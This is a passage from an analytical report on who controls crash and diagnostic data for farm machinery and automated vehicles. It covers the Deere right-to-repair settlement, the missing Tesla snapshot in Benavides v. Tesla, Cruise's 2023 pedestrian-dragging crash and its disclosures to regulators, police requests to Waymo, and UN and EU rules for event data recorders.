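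The software restriction also affected who held the evidence. A large Deere tractor can have more than 20 control units, and replacing one requires reprogramming, which only dealers could do. Technicians reprogrammed control units on Deere farm machines 1.8 million times worldwide in the year to June 2023. A farmer who suspected that a faulty control unit had caused an accident would have needed a dealer to replace it, and the old unit might well have stayed at the dealership. Deere's dealers are independent businesses, but they depend on Deere for their stock and contracts.

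### Is it dangerous to let owners in?

In its March 2025 answer to the FTC's complaint, Deere (2025) denied breaking the law and said the limits on its software protect customer safety, security and the environment. The FTC called these concerns a pretext and quoted a dealer who described environmental compliance as "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation". Deere replied that the complaint took such quotations out of context.

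The quotations are evidence of motive, but a company with a selfish motive can still be right about the danger. The danger of access depends on what the owner does with the tool. Reading a fault code does not move the machine or change its software, so the safety argument hardly applies. A readout can include private information, such as where the machine has been, which raises a modest security concern, but that information usually belongs to the owner.

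Clearing a code is riskier because an owner could clear a warning about a real fault and then send a worker out on the tractor, though the reduced tool already allowed this. Deere's case for restricting access is strongest for reprogramming and for disabling security functions such as an immobiliser, since a mistake could change how a heavy machine behaves and a thief could use the same functions. But even the dealer tool only installs software files that Deere supplies. According to the FTC, it does not let a technician alter them or see the source code. The remaining risk is mostly of someone installing the wrong file or calibrating the machine badly, and a dealer's technician can make those mistakes too.

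Owners have a comparatively strong interest in reading codes. A breakdown at harvest time is expensive, and after an accident the owner may be the first person who needs to know what went wrong. This favours open access to reading codes and closer control over erasing and reprogramming. The settlement treats reading, erasing and reprogramming much more alike.

### The settlement

Farmers had already brought their own class action, which Deere settled for $99 million in April 2026. On 8 July 2026 Deere also settled with the FTC and the states, without admitting wrongdoing. Raza (2026) reported in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* that Deere agreed to pay the states $1 million towards their costs.

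The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Deere to give owners and independent repairers tools equivalent to those of its dealers for ten years, on "fair and reasonable terms". These include:

- viewing fault codes, and both live and stored readings from the machine
- clearing fault codes and the diagnostic information that goes with them
- replacing and reprogramming control units
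- disabling or resetting electronic locks and other security functions when a repair requires it.

Deere has until 31 December 2026 to offer diagnostics and reprogramming offline, which will help anyone who needs a readout in a field without a signal. The tools for clearing codes and reprogramming engines from one outside supplier have to wait for that supplier's approval.

According to the FTC's announcement, the order gains the force of law when the judge signs it. At the end of July the FTC still listed the case as pending, but Deere had agreed to comply in the meantime. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2026) praised the result, although he had voted against bringing the suit 18 months earlier, partly because it interrupted settlement talks. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* says this settlement, unlike earlier ones, "actually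 has teeth".

Few farmers so far use PRO Service, the tool Deere launched in 2025. It has about a thousand users a day, according to a Wired report quoted in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026). The United States has at least 1.8 million Deere farm machines.

The settlement lets many more people read and erase a machine's records, but it requires no tool that saves a code before someone clears it, so evidence can be lost. If a tractor injures a farm worker, the farmer may face a claim and can now clear the codes without visiting a dealer. The order gives the worker no access to the records, so the worker would have to go through the farmer, Deere or a court.

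Deere could narrow this gap fairly easily. The order already provides for the tool to check who is using it and whether that person may see a particular machine's details. It could also save a copy of the codes before clearing them and record who cleared them and when, much like the log of interventions that new EU machinery rules require.

### Autonomous tractors

Deere also makes tractors that work a field with nobody in the cab. The order does not mention autonomy, but it covers any past, current or future Deere farm product that depends on digital electronics. That includes autonomous tractors, so their owners should be able to read a fault code from a failed camera or brake valve.

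Owners' access to records of the tractor's driving decisions is much less certain. If the tractor hits someone because its software misclassified a person as a fence post, there may be no fault code, and the useful evidence would be the camera images and the software's interpretation of them. The order's "stored equipment readings" might include these. But owners are entitled only to the equivalent of what dealers get, or to what they need to restore the machine to its factory condition. If Deere sends the images to its own engineers and not to its dealers, it could argue that a farmer has no right to them, because a tractor that hit someone may already be in factory condition and the images wouldn't be needed to restore it.

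## A car that uploaded its crash data and deleted its own copy: Benavides v. Tesla

After a serious crash, Tesla's cars send images and software data to the company. In one Florida case, Tesla told a victim's family for more than a year that it did not have this data, although the file had been on its servers since the night of the accident.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction near Key Largo. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through the junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

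The NTSB did not investigate the crash, according to a statement quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*. No safety board took charge of the evidence, unlike at Muan, where ARAIB did. That left the evidence to the Florida Highway Patrol and, later, the victims' lawyers.

### One file, two copies

The car's computer packed its crash data into a single archive file, which Tesla calls a snapshot. The file contained camera video, EDR data and messages from the network that connects the car's control units. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, a hostile but detailed account of the trial transcripts, gives the file's name as "snapshot_collision_airbag-deployment.tar", which suggests that the airbag deployment triggered the snapshot.

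Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over the case, described Tesla's normal procedure in the same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025):

1. The car compresses the snapshot and sends it to Tesla over the air.
2. Tesla's system enters it in an index under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer.
3. The system unpacks the snapshot and spreads its files across Tesla's servers, with a second index entry under the ID of the trip.
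4. Tesla can use the files to make an "augmented video", which shows what the car's software was detecting and commanding before the crash.

*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui of the Washington Post, reports that the car "unlinked" its own copy of the snapshot, marking it for deletion, after Tesla's server confirmed that it had received the file. According to court testimony, this is standard practice. Electrek reports that Tesla's server logs show the file there at 18:16 Pacific time (21:16 in Florida), two minutes after the crash.

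Deleting a file after a confirmed upload is reasonable on a computer with limited storage. But after the fatal crash, Tesla, which might be liable, had the only copy anyone could easily open.

### The police ask for help

Corporal David Riso, the Highway Patrol's lead investigator, asked a Tesla lawyer in May 2019 whether he needed a subpoena to get the crash data. Riso testified that the lawyer said a letter would do and told him what to write in it. Tesla responded with call logs and other data from the car's touchscreen computer, plus the owner's manual, but not the snapshot.

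In June Riso took two control units to a Tesla service centre in Coral Gables, where Tesla's lawyer had arranged a meeting. They were the media control unit, which runs the touchscreen, and the Autopilot control unit, which contained the deleted snapshot. A technician plugged the media unit into another Tesla and copied some data to Riso's thumb drive, but told him the data were corrupted.

The technician later swore that he had never powered on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. The company acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data at the time of the visit, which means the unit had power that day.

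### Tesla reports that it has no snapshot

Naibel's sister, Neima Benavides, sued Tesla in April 2021. Angulo sued in August 2022, and the court combined the two cases. Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and an augmented video. Tesla found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It told the court that it had searched both indexes and the servers and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot.

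In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to hand over any further logs and augmented video that existed, but the two sides could not agree on how to put this into a written order. At a second hearing in May, Tesla said that it had no more log data. In August the plaintiffs obtained the control units from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years.

Both sides inspected the units on 30 October 2024. Tesla extracted more log data from the media unit but still produced no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the entire snapshot from the Autopilot unit's data and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla has since admitted that it had the snapshot all along.

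### Why the deleted copy was still there

Deleting a file usually leaves its data on the chip until the computer reuses the space. A file system keeps an index that links each file's name to the places where its data are stored. Unlinking a file removes that link and marks the space as free.

Deleted data often last longer in flash memory because it cannot overwrite old data directly. It writes in small units called pages but can erase only whole blocks of many pages. New data therefore go to empty pages elsewhere, and the old data remain until the memory's controller erases their block. The controller does this in the background and needs power to do it, so an unpowered chip in police storage keeps its deleted files, although its memory cells slowly lose their charge over the years.

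Switching the unit on was risky for the same reason. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that powering it up starts automatic processes, which can include a software update. The new software might overwrite the snapshot, which was in free space. The snapshot survived the service centre visit in 2019 partly by luck.

In 2024 Tesla proposed powering on the Autopilot unit to see what data it contained. One of the plaintiffs' consultants, a self-described hacker known as greentheonly, objected strongly. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that he would suggest the same thing if he wanted to destroy the evidence. The experts instead worked from a forensic image of the whole chip, including the space marked as free.

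Greentheonly searched the image on a laptop in a Starbucks near Miami airport and within minutes found the data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received them. Moore also found the snapshot's hash and its exact path on Tesla's server, so an examiner could check Tesla's copy against the hash.

Tesla called this an "unconventional and untested" way of recovering data and argued that it had no reason to try it. The objection is partly fair, since few companies search deleted space in response to a routine request. But the file was also on Tesla's own servers, where retrieving it did not require such methods.

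Other owners may not have a control unit to examine. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson recalled that insurers sold wrecked cars for salvage and the parts ended up all over North America. Philip Koopman, an engineer who reviews the safety of automated vehicles, advised owners to let nobody touch the computer after a serious crash and to establish chain of custody for the memory card inside it. Neither man worked on the Benavides case.

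Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. A safer design would keep the car's copy after the upload and lock it, as EDRs lock their records when an airbag fires. The car could also send its owner the file's hash and the server's confirmation of receipt. With the hash and confirmation, the Benavides family could have challenged Tesla's answer in 2023 without opening a control unit.

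### What the data showed

The experts used the snapshot to make their own augmented video. It shows the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It also shows the car planning a path straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs argued from separate log data that the radar had detected the Tahoe much earlier.

At a constant 62 mph, the distances correspond to these times:

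| Event | Distance from impact | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the Tahoe (plaintiffs' claim) | More than 350 feet (107 m) | More than 3.8 seconds |
| Software detects a vehicle | 170 feet (52 m) | 1.9 seconds |
| Autopilot shuts off | About 150 feet (46 m) | 1.65 seconds |
| Software detects a pedestrian | 116 feet (35 m) | 1.3 seconds |

The court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives the time at which Autopilot shut off, among the facts that Bloom found neither side seriously disputed. The car displayed a visual alert when Autopilot shut off but didn't give the cause. It had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning of them and never started emergency braking.

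At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the car needed about 48 metres to stop. Braking the instant the software detected the Tahoe might just have avoided the crash, while braking when it detected the pedestrian would have cut the impact speed to roughly 50 km/h. Any delay would have made either outcome worse.

Whether the car should have braked is less clear. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 mph on that road. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator also disabled emergency braking, and Moore never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have activated. McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds, away.

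Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the snapshot "amazingly helpful" because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, stressed that the car had not warned McGee that the road was ending. Both points can be true, and the jury blamed both the driver and the company.

The two sides also described the car's warnings differently. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. Bloom's June 2025 order mentions an alert, 66 seconds before impact, that cruise control would not brake. After that, it mentions only the alert when Autopilot shut off. Both accounts can be right only if the other warnings came between 75 and 66 seconds before impact.

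An ordinary EDR could have recorded the car's speed and McGee's foot on the accelerator, but it would not have shown that the software had detected a pedestrian. It also would not have contained the map data that Moore described at trial. That data marked the area as restricted for Autopilot's steering function, yet Autopilot had stayed on.

### Lost or hidden?

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberate concealment. They argued that Tesla had received and correctly indexed the snapshot, and that someone had later gone into the servers and tried to delete it. They also accused the company of steering Riso away from the snapshot and of trying to overwrite the car's copy once the plaintiffs had access to it. They added that Tesla was producing augmented videos in two California cases while telling them it could not make one.

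Testimony from an engineer and manager on Tesla's Autopilot team partly supports them. The witness said someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. No court has adopted that testimony as a finding.

Tesla maintained it had searched diligently and made an honest mistake. Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" and called the affair a "perfect storm". Tesla also had some reason to want the data found, because the snapshot supported its case against McGee.

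The testimony about deletion seems to clash with Tesla's admission that the file was on its servers throughout. Perhaps the index entries disappeared while the files remained, much as they did in the car. That would explain why Tesla's searches failed, but it wouldn't show whether a person or a software fault removed the entries. It would also help explain the company's behaviour in 2019, because the lawyer who dealt with Riso may not have known the file existed. The withdrawn testimony about the service centre remains awkward for Tesla either way.

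Bloom ruled on the dispute on 14 April 2025, three months before the trial. The plaintiffs had asked her to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial or, failing that, to treat the car as proven defective. Both penalties require strong proof of bad faith, and she was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information or deliberately attempted to destroy evidence". She found that Tesla had been negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs for recovering and testing the data. She saw no lasting damage to their case, since they now had everything they had asked for.

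Tesla later overstated this ruling by citing it as a finding that there had been no cover-up. Bloom found too little evidence of intent to justify severe penalties, but did not find that nobody at Tesla had acted intentionally. The ruling also came before the jury heard the witnesses.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. This appears to confuse two cases. Electrek's earlier coverage attributes the October order to another judge, Michael Robinson, in a separate Florida wrongful-death case against Tesla, so the order is evidence of how Tesla handled that case rather than *Benavides*.

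### What the verdict decided

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent to blame, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). The jury set compensation at about $129 million, and Tesla's share of that was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

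The claims that went to trial were defective design and failure to warn. Neither was about hiding evidence, so the verdict does not establish whether Tesla concealed the snapshot. Tesla's handling of the file could not have caused the injuries, because it came after the crash.

That timing mattered for the punitive damages because Bloom had written before the trial that evidence supporting them must be connected to the harm the plaintiffs suffered. According to Tesla, after the jury had heard the evidence about the missing data, she ruled that it was irrelevant to punitive damages. But she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects, and she refused Tesla's request for a corrective jury instruction.

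The evidence may still have influenced the amount. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Koopman and Nelson put more weight on Tesla's marketing and its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. We can't tell from the amount alone which explanation is right.

Angulo and Neima Benavides say they turned down a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know how Tesla had treated them. If they had accepted, there would have been no trial testimony about the snapshot, and much less of its history would be public.

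### The appeal

On 29 August 2025, Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued, among other things, that the evidence about its data handling had unfairly prejudiced the jury. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

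Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief asking the court to throw out the judgment. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to remove the punitive damages or limit them to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

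Business groups supported Tesla on the same day. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for leaving out features that were not standard in 2019, such as camera-based driver monitoring. It lists two issues for the appeal, liability and punitive damages, and neither is about the snapshot. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

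## Robotaxi records held by the operator: the Cruise crash of 2023 and police requests to Waymo

The experts in *Benavides* found the missing crash data in a control unit that the police had stored for five years. A robotaxi belongs to its operator, so after a crash the company may have the whole car back the same night. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), recovered one of its cars within hours of the car dragging a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The police could have impounded the car, but they let Cruise take it away in exchange for a 14-second video that did not show the dragging.

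Most of the public evidence comes from a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash. Parts of Exponent's analysis are blacked out to protect Cruise's business secrets.

### Nine seconds

At about 9:29 pm the empty Cruise car and a Nissan in the next lane drove off from a traffic light that had just turned green. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

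| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 seconds | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h without braking | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 seconds | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres ahead of the point of impact | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 seconds | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 31 km/h |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 30 km/h |
| 0.23 seconds | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
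| 1.78 seconds | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 seconds | It moves off again with her underneath | Rising to 12 km/h |
| 5.8 seconds | It detects a mismatch between its wheel speeds and begins to stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 seconds | It stops for good, about 6 metres further on | 0 |

The Cruise car moved a second time because its software got the point of impact wrong. The software located an impact by looking up the last tracked position of the object involved. Just before the collision, the woman was so low and so close that the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classed the crash as a side impact.

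The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was if it had classed the crash as a frontal impact. It classed the crash as a side impact instead, and it was programmed to respond to that kind of impact by pulling over into the outermost lane, away from traffic, to reach its minimal risk condition. It was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was labelled wrongly on its map, so it moved to find a better place to stop. Exponent called the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. The car would probably have stayed still if either error had been avoided.

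The car's software did not detect that it was dragging a woman, although her legs were visible to the left side camera throughout. The car stopped because her body was holding back a wheel, and the software classified this as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. A mechanic reading this car's fault memory might have found a wheel problem but no sign that a person had caused it.

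Exponent's summary says the car might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. The Nissan had hit her two seconds before that, so the summary is hard to reconcile with the calculation. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the same calculation to argue that the car had time to stop. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would have got out to look before driving on.

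### Should a car move after a crash?

Koopman's main objection is that the car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, without human approval. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, so waiting for them would have taken very little time. He suspects that public anger over stalled robotaxis blocking San Francisco's streets had pushed Cruise towards clearing the lane quickly. That aim was reasonable when a sensor had failed, but it was dangerous when the car had just hit something it could not identify.

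Having a person approve the pull-over might not have been enough. According to notes from a Cruise meeting, the remote staff had described the crash as a "minor collision". An operator who relied on that description to approve a pull-over would do no better than the software, so the check would have to include looking for people under and around the car.

Cruise fixed the immediate problem with a software update and recalled 950 vehicles. The recall notice, which NHTSA quoted when it closed its investigation, concerned cars that might pull over after a collision when they should stay still. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

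### Four videos and a live feed

The car had recorded its surroundings with cameras and lidar, along with its speed, steering and wheel rotation. It had also recorded how its software classified nearby objects and predicted their paths, which allowed Exponent to reconstruct the side-impact error. Almost nobody outside Cruise saw more of this data than the videos Cruise had made from it.

| Video | When Cruise had it | Does it show the dragging? | Who else received or saw it |
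|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Within seconds | No | Nobody, as far as the published evidence shows |
| 14 seconds | 9:32 pm | No | Police |
| 21 seconds (the 14-second video, slowed down) | 10:04 pm | No | Journalists, by screen sharing |
| 45 seconds, from nine cameras | 2:14 am | Yes | Regulators and city officials, at different times |

The car sent the short videos over the network automatically. To get the 45-second video, Cruise had to retrieve the car and then offload its data. It began the offload at 1:30 am, and the video was ready 44 minutes later, but the system didn't notify staff until 6:28 am, after it had processed everything else from the car. For more than four hours, the best evidence of the dragging was on Cruise's servers and nobody at the company knew it was available.

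Some people working for Cruise had seen signs of the dragging much earlier. A contractor at the scene noticed blood and skin on the road two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Photographs of this were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 am. More than 100 employees opened that database over the following day, but its access log could not show who had looked at which files.

The remote staff may have seen the dragging live. One operator told a colleague, according to the colleague's notes, that you could "see and hear the bumps", and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned about these two only after Cruise had laid off a quarter of its workforce, and one declined an interview while the other did not reply. The 14-second and 45-second videos have no sound, so they cannot confirm the first operator's account. The investigation never established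 exactly what the remote team saw (Fortune, 2024). Koopman found no mention of a systematic effort to preserve communication logs or the car's configuration, beyond downloading data from the car.

At 3:45 am Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from the remote centre's technical data that the car had moved forward with the woman apparently underneath. He posted this in a company chat channel with 77 people. More than 100 employees knew before the first meetings with officials that day.

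### What the officials saw

Cruise planned to play the 45-second video on 3 October, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Wood played it from home over an internet connection that kept failing.

In an email before the meeting, NHTSA had asked how the car behaved "following impact" and whether the car or the remote staff could tell that someone was trapped. While preparing, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly". But at the meeting the video kept freezing or blacking out, and on one showing Wood paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received the complete file at 1:40 pm, less than three hours after the meeting.

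That afternoon Wood played the same video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, and this time the connection worked. A fire official noticed the car moving again and asked for a replay. They watched it as many as six times, and Cruise confirmed that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Two of the four Cruise employees in the meeting had never seen the video, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

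The meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, caused the most trouble. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the rest from another agency. Most of the Cruise employees whose accounts Quinn Emanuel reported thought Wood had played the 45-second version, but one agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security team examined Wood's computer and confirmed that he had the file and had shared his screen for over 20 minutes, but could not tell which video he had played or whether it had run to the end.

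Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Wood had played, or tried to play, the 45-second video, and that the connection had disrupted the end. This fits a later exchange on 13 October, when Cruise showed the DMV a longer video from six cameras and an official reportedly complained that it was "not the video we saw" and asked for the nine-camera view. But the account of that exchange comes from Cruise's employees, and Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators.

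Cruise could have avoided the dispute by sending the DMV a file on 3 October, but it didn't upload one until 13 October. NHTSA received its copy on 3 October, and nobody disputes what that copy contained.

A Cruise employee told a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, about the crash by telephone. He says he offered to show the video, but the commission's analyst swore that he made no such offer. Internal Cruise messages from before the dispute with the commission partly support the employee's account. The commission received the video on 19 October, the deadline it had set.

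### Did Cruise mean to hide it?

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude and a fixation on early news stories that left out the Nissan. Nobody was in overall charge, and each team prepared for its own meeting. The law firm added that hiding the dragging from the DMV would have made little sense when Cruise was giving the video to NHTSA and discussing it with the city.

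This is a fair argument against an organised cover-up, but a much less convincing defence of the people who noticed that regulators had missed the dragging and said nothing. After the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's team marked the question about the car's movement "[Not discussed]" in its notes. Interviewees recalled that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not asked and said something like "we dodged a bullet". For hours after its leaders knew otherwise, Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

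The investigators were not fully independent either. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing on GM's.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations everywhere. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, and the company cut its workforce by 24 percent. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record in order to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise admitted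 submitting the false report and agreed to pay $500,000. The three-year agreement puts the charge on hold as long as the company keeps to its terms.

The admission weakens Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, at least for the written report. The firm had attributed that report's omissions to lawyers who misunderstood what NHTSA required and left a paralegal to file it with little oversight.

### A crash report is not the data

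The false record was a report under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. A crash counts if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and someone was hurt or property was damaged. In 2023 a company had to file its first report within a day of learning of the crash and an update on the tenth day. If it had important new information, it had to file another update by the middle of the following month. In 2025 NHTSA extended the first deadline for serious crashes from one day to five.

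The company fills in a form that includes a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash. The form does not contain camera footage or sensor logs, which NHTSA has to request separately.

A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote Cruise's first report. The deputy general counsel, who did know, was one of the people asked to approve it. The report described events only up to the collision, and Cruise filed it at 2:37 pm on 3 October, 57 minutes after sending NHTSA the video that showed the dragging. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the pedestrian. One replied that there was none, referring to the pedestrian's medical condition, so the paralegal reported no updates. The dragging first appeared in a third report on 3 November, after GM had pressed for it.

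NHTSA therefore had accurate footage and an incomplete description of the same crash on the same afternoon. Reports in a standard format let a regulator count crashes and compare companies without watching thousands of videos, but the company decides what to include. Footage is harder to slant, but someone has to watch it to the end.

In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over the two deficient reports. Cruise had also reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The order required Cruise to report regularly on its operations, software updates and known traffic violations for at least two years. It did not require Cruise to attach raw data to future crash reports, which would have let NHTSA check the written accounts against the recordings.

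### Police requests to Waymo

The Standing General Order is of little help to local police, because reports go to NHTSA and an operator does not have to report a crash that its robotaxi only filmed. Police who want the footage have to ask the operator.

Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order before it gives police footage from its robotaxis, for privacy reasons. A robotaxi films everyone it passes, and nearly all of them have nothing to do with a crime. If Waymo gave footage to any officer who asked, the police could follow a person across a city by requesting video from one car after another. To get a warrant, an officer must convince a judge that the footage is likely to contain evidence, and the judge can limit the warrant to a particular place and time.

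Police have good reasons to want a faster answer. A hit-and-run driver can repair or abandon the car within days, and the operator may delete the video before a judge signs a warrant. An officer may not know whether a passing robotaxi recorded the crash, which makes a warrant hard to justify.

Waymo could insist on a warrant and still respond to police requests straight away. It could tell the police whether it has footage of a given place and time, save a copy, and release it when the warrant arrives. Bystanders would keep almost all of the protection a warrant gives them, and the footage would not be deleted while the police were getting one.

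A warrant can also get the police better evidence than an informal deal. Cruise handed over its 14-second video within hours, and in return the police gave up the chance to impound the car. The video showed that the Nissan had hit the woman first, but it was only the short clip Cruise had at that point. A warrant could have covered the car and all its recordings.

Privacy is a weaker reason to delay releasing footage when the robotaxi itself has hit someone. The operator may be liable, and its staff can study the footage while the injured person waits for a court order. The operator can still blur bystanders' faces before releasing the footage.

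Federal accident investigators at the NTSB have their own legal powers to obtain records. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old crossing a street in a school zone in Santa Monica. Less than six weeks later the NTSB published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which traced the car's route from its last passenger drop-off. However, the NTSB investigates only a small share of road crashes, and local police usually handle ordinary hit-and-runs.

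## Rules for recorders in automated vehicles: the UN, China, the EU and the United States

Tesla and Cruise decided most of what their cars recorded about a crash and where the data went. The law sets a minimum, which varies between countries, and since 2020 regulators have been extending it to self-driving cars.

UNECE writes many of these rules under two treaties. Members of the 1958 Agreement, including the EU countries, the United Kingdom and Japan, accept each other's approvals of vehicles that comply with a UN Regulation. Members of the 1998 Agreement vote on Global Technical Regulations. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member should then start putting the regulation into its own law or notify the others that it cannot. Because the United States and China belong only to the 1998 Agreement, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted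 its new rules for automated driving under both treaties in June 2026, as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26.

### The crash recorder in an ordinary car

Every new car and van sold in the EU has needed an EDR since July 2024, under Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the EU's general law on vehicle safety. New types of lorry and bus have needed one since January 2026, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2220* (2024) sets out the tests for their recorders. The driver cannot switch the recorder off.

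UN Regulation 160 sets the technical requirements for recorders in cars and vans. A change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, forwards or sideways, triggers a recording. The regulation also requires a recording when a car activates a device that protects people outside it, such as a bonnet that pops up to cushion a pedestrian's head. That activation locks the record, as an airbag deployment does.

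The main data are the car's speed, accelerator position, brake pedal use, steering, seat belts, airbag timing and the change in speed during the impact. The regulation does not require manufacturers to fit extra sensors. But if an installed sensor has failed, the recorder must note the failure, so that an investigator can tell a broken sensor from one that was never there.

The regulation excludes audio, video, the vehicle identification number, the location, information about the driver, and the date and time. These exclusions protect privacy and do little harm while the recorder is still in the wreck, because the investigator can see which car it came from. Once someone removes it, only the chain of custody connects it to a particular car and crash. UNECE's *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026), which adapts the regulation to automated vehicles, keeps the exclusions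 and widens "driver" to "any user", presumably because an automated car may not have a driver.

### Who was driving?

Regulation 160 defines the brake entry in an EDR record as whether the pedal was pressed, and the accelerator entry as the acceleration the driver requested. If software brakes the vehicle, the record can show the speed falling while nobody touches either pedal. This suggests that software was in control, but ordinary cruise control leaves the same pattern, and a driver coasting towards a red light leaves a similar one. Without a date and time in the record, an investigator also cannot match it to the manufacturer's telemetry by timestamp.

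UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, introduced the DSSAD to fill this gap. The drafting group delivered that part of the regulation in 2020, according to the session reports attached to UNECE's *Guidance on Event Data Recorder (EDR) Performance Elements* (2020). The DSSAD records handovers between driver and software, severe faults, detected collisions, and the start and end of emergency manoeuvres. It also records the time when the EDR is triggered, which the EDR itself does not record.

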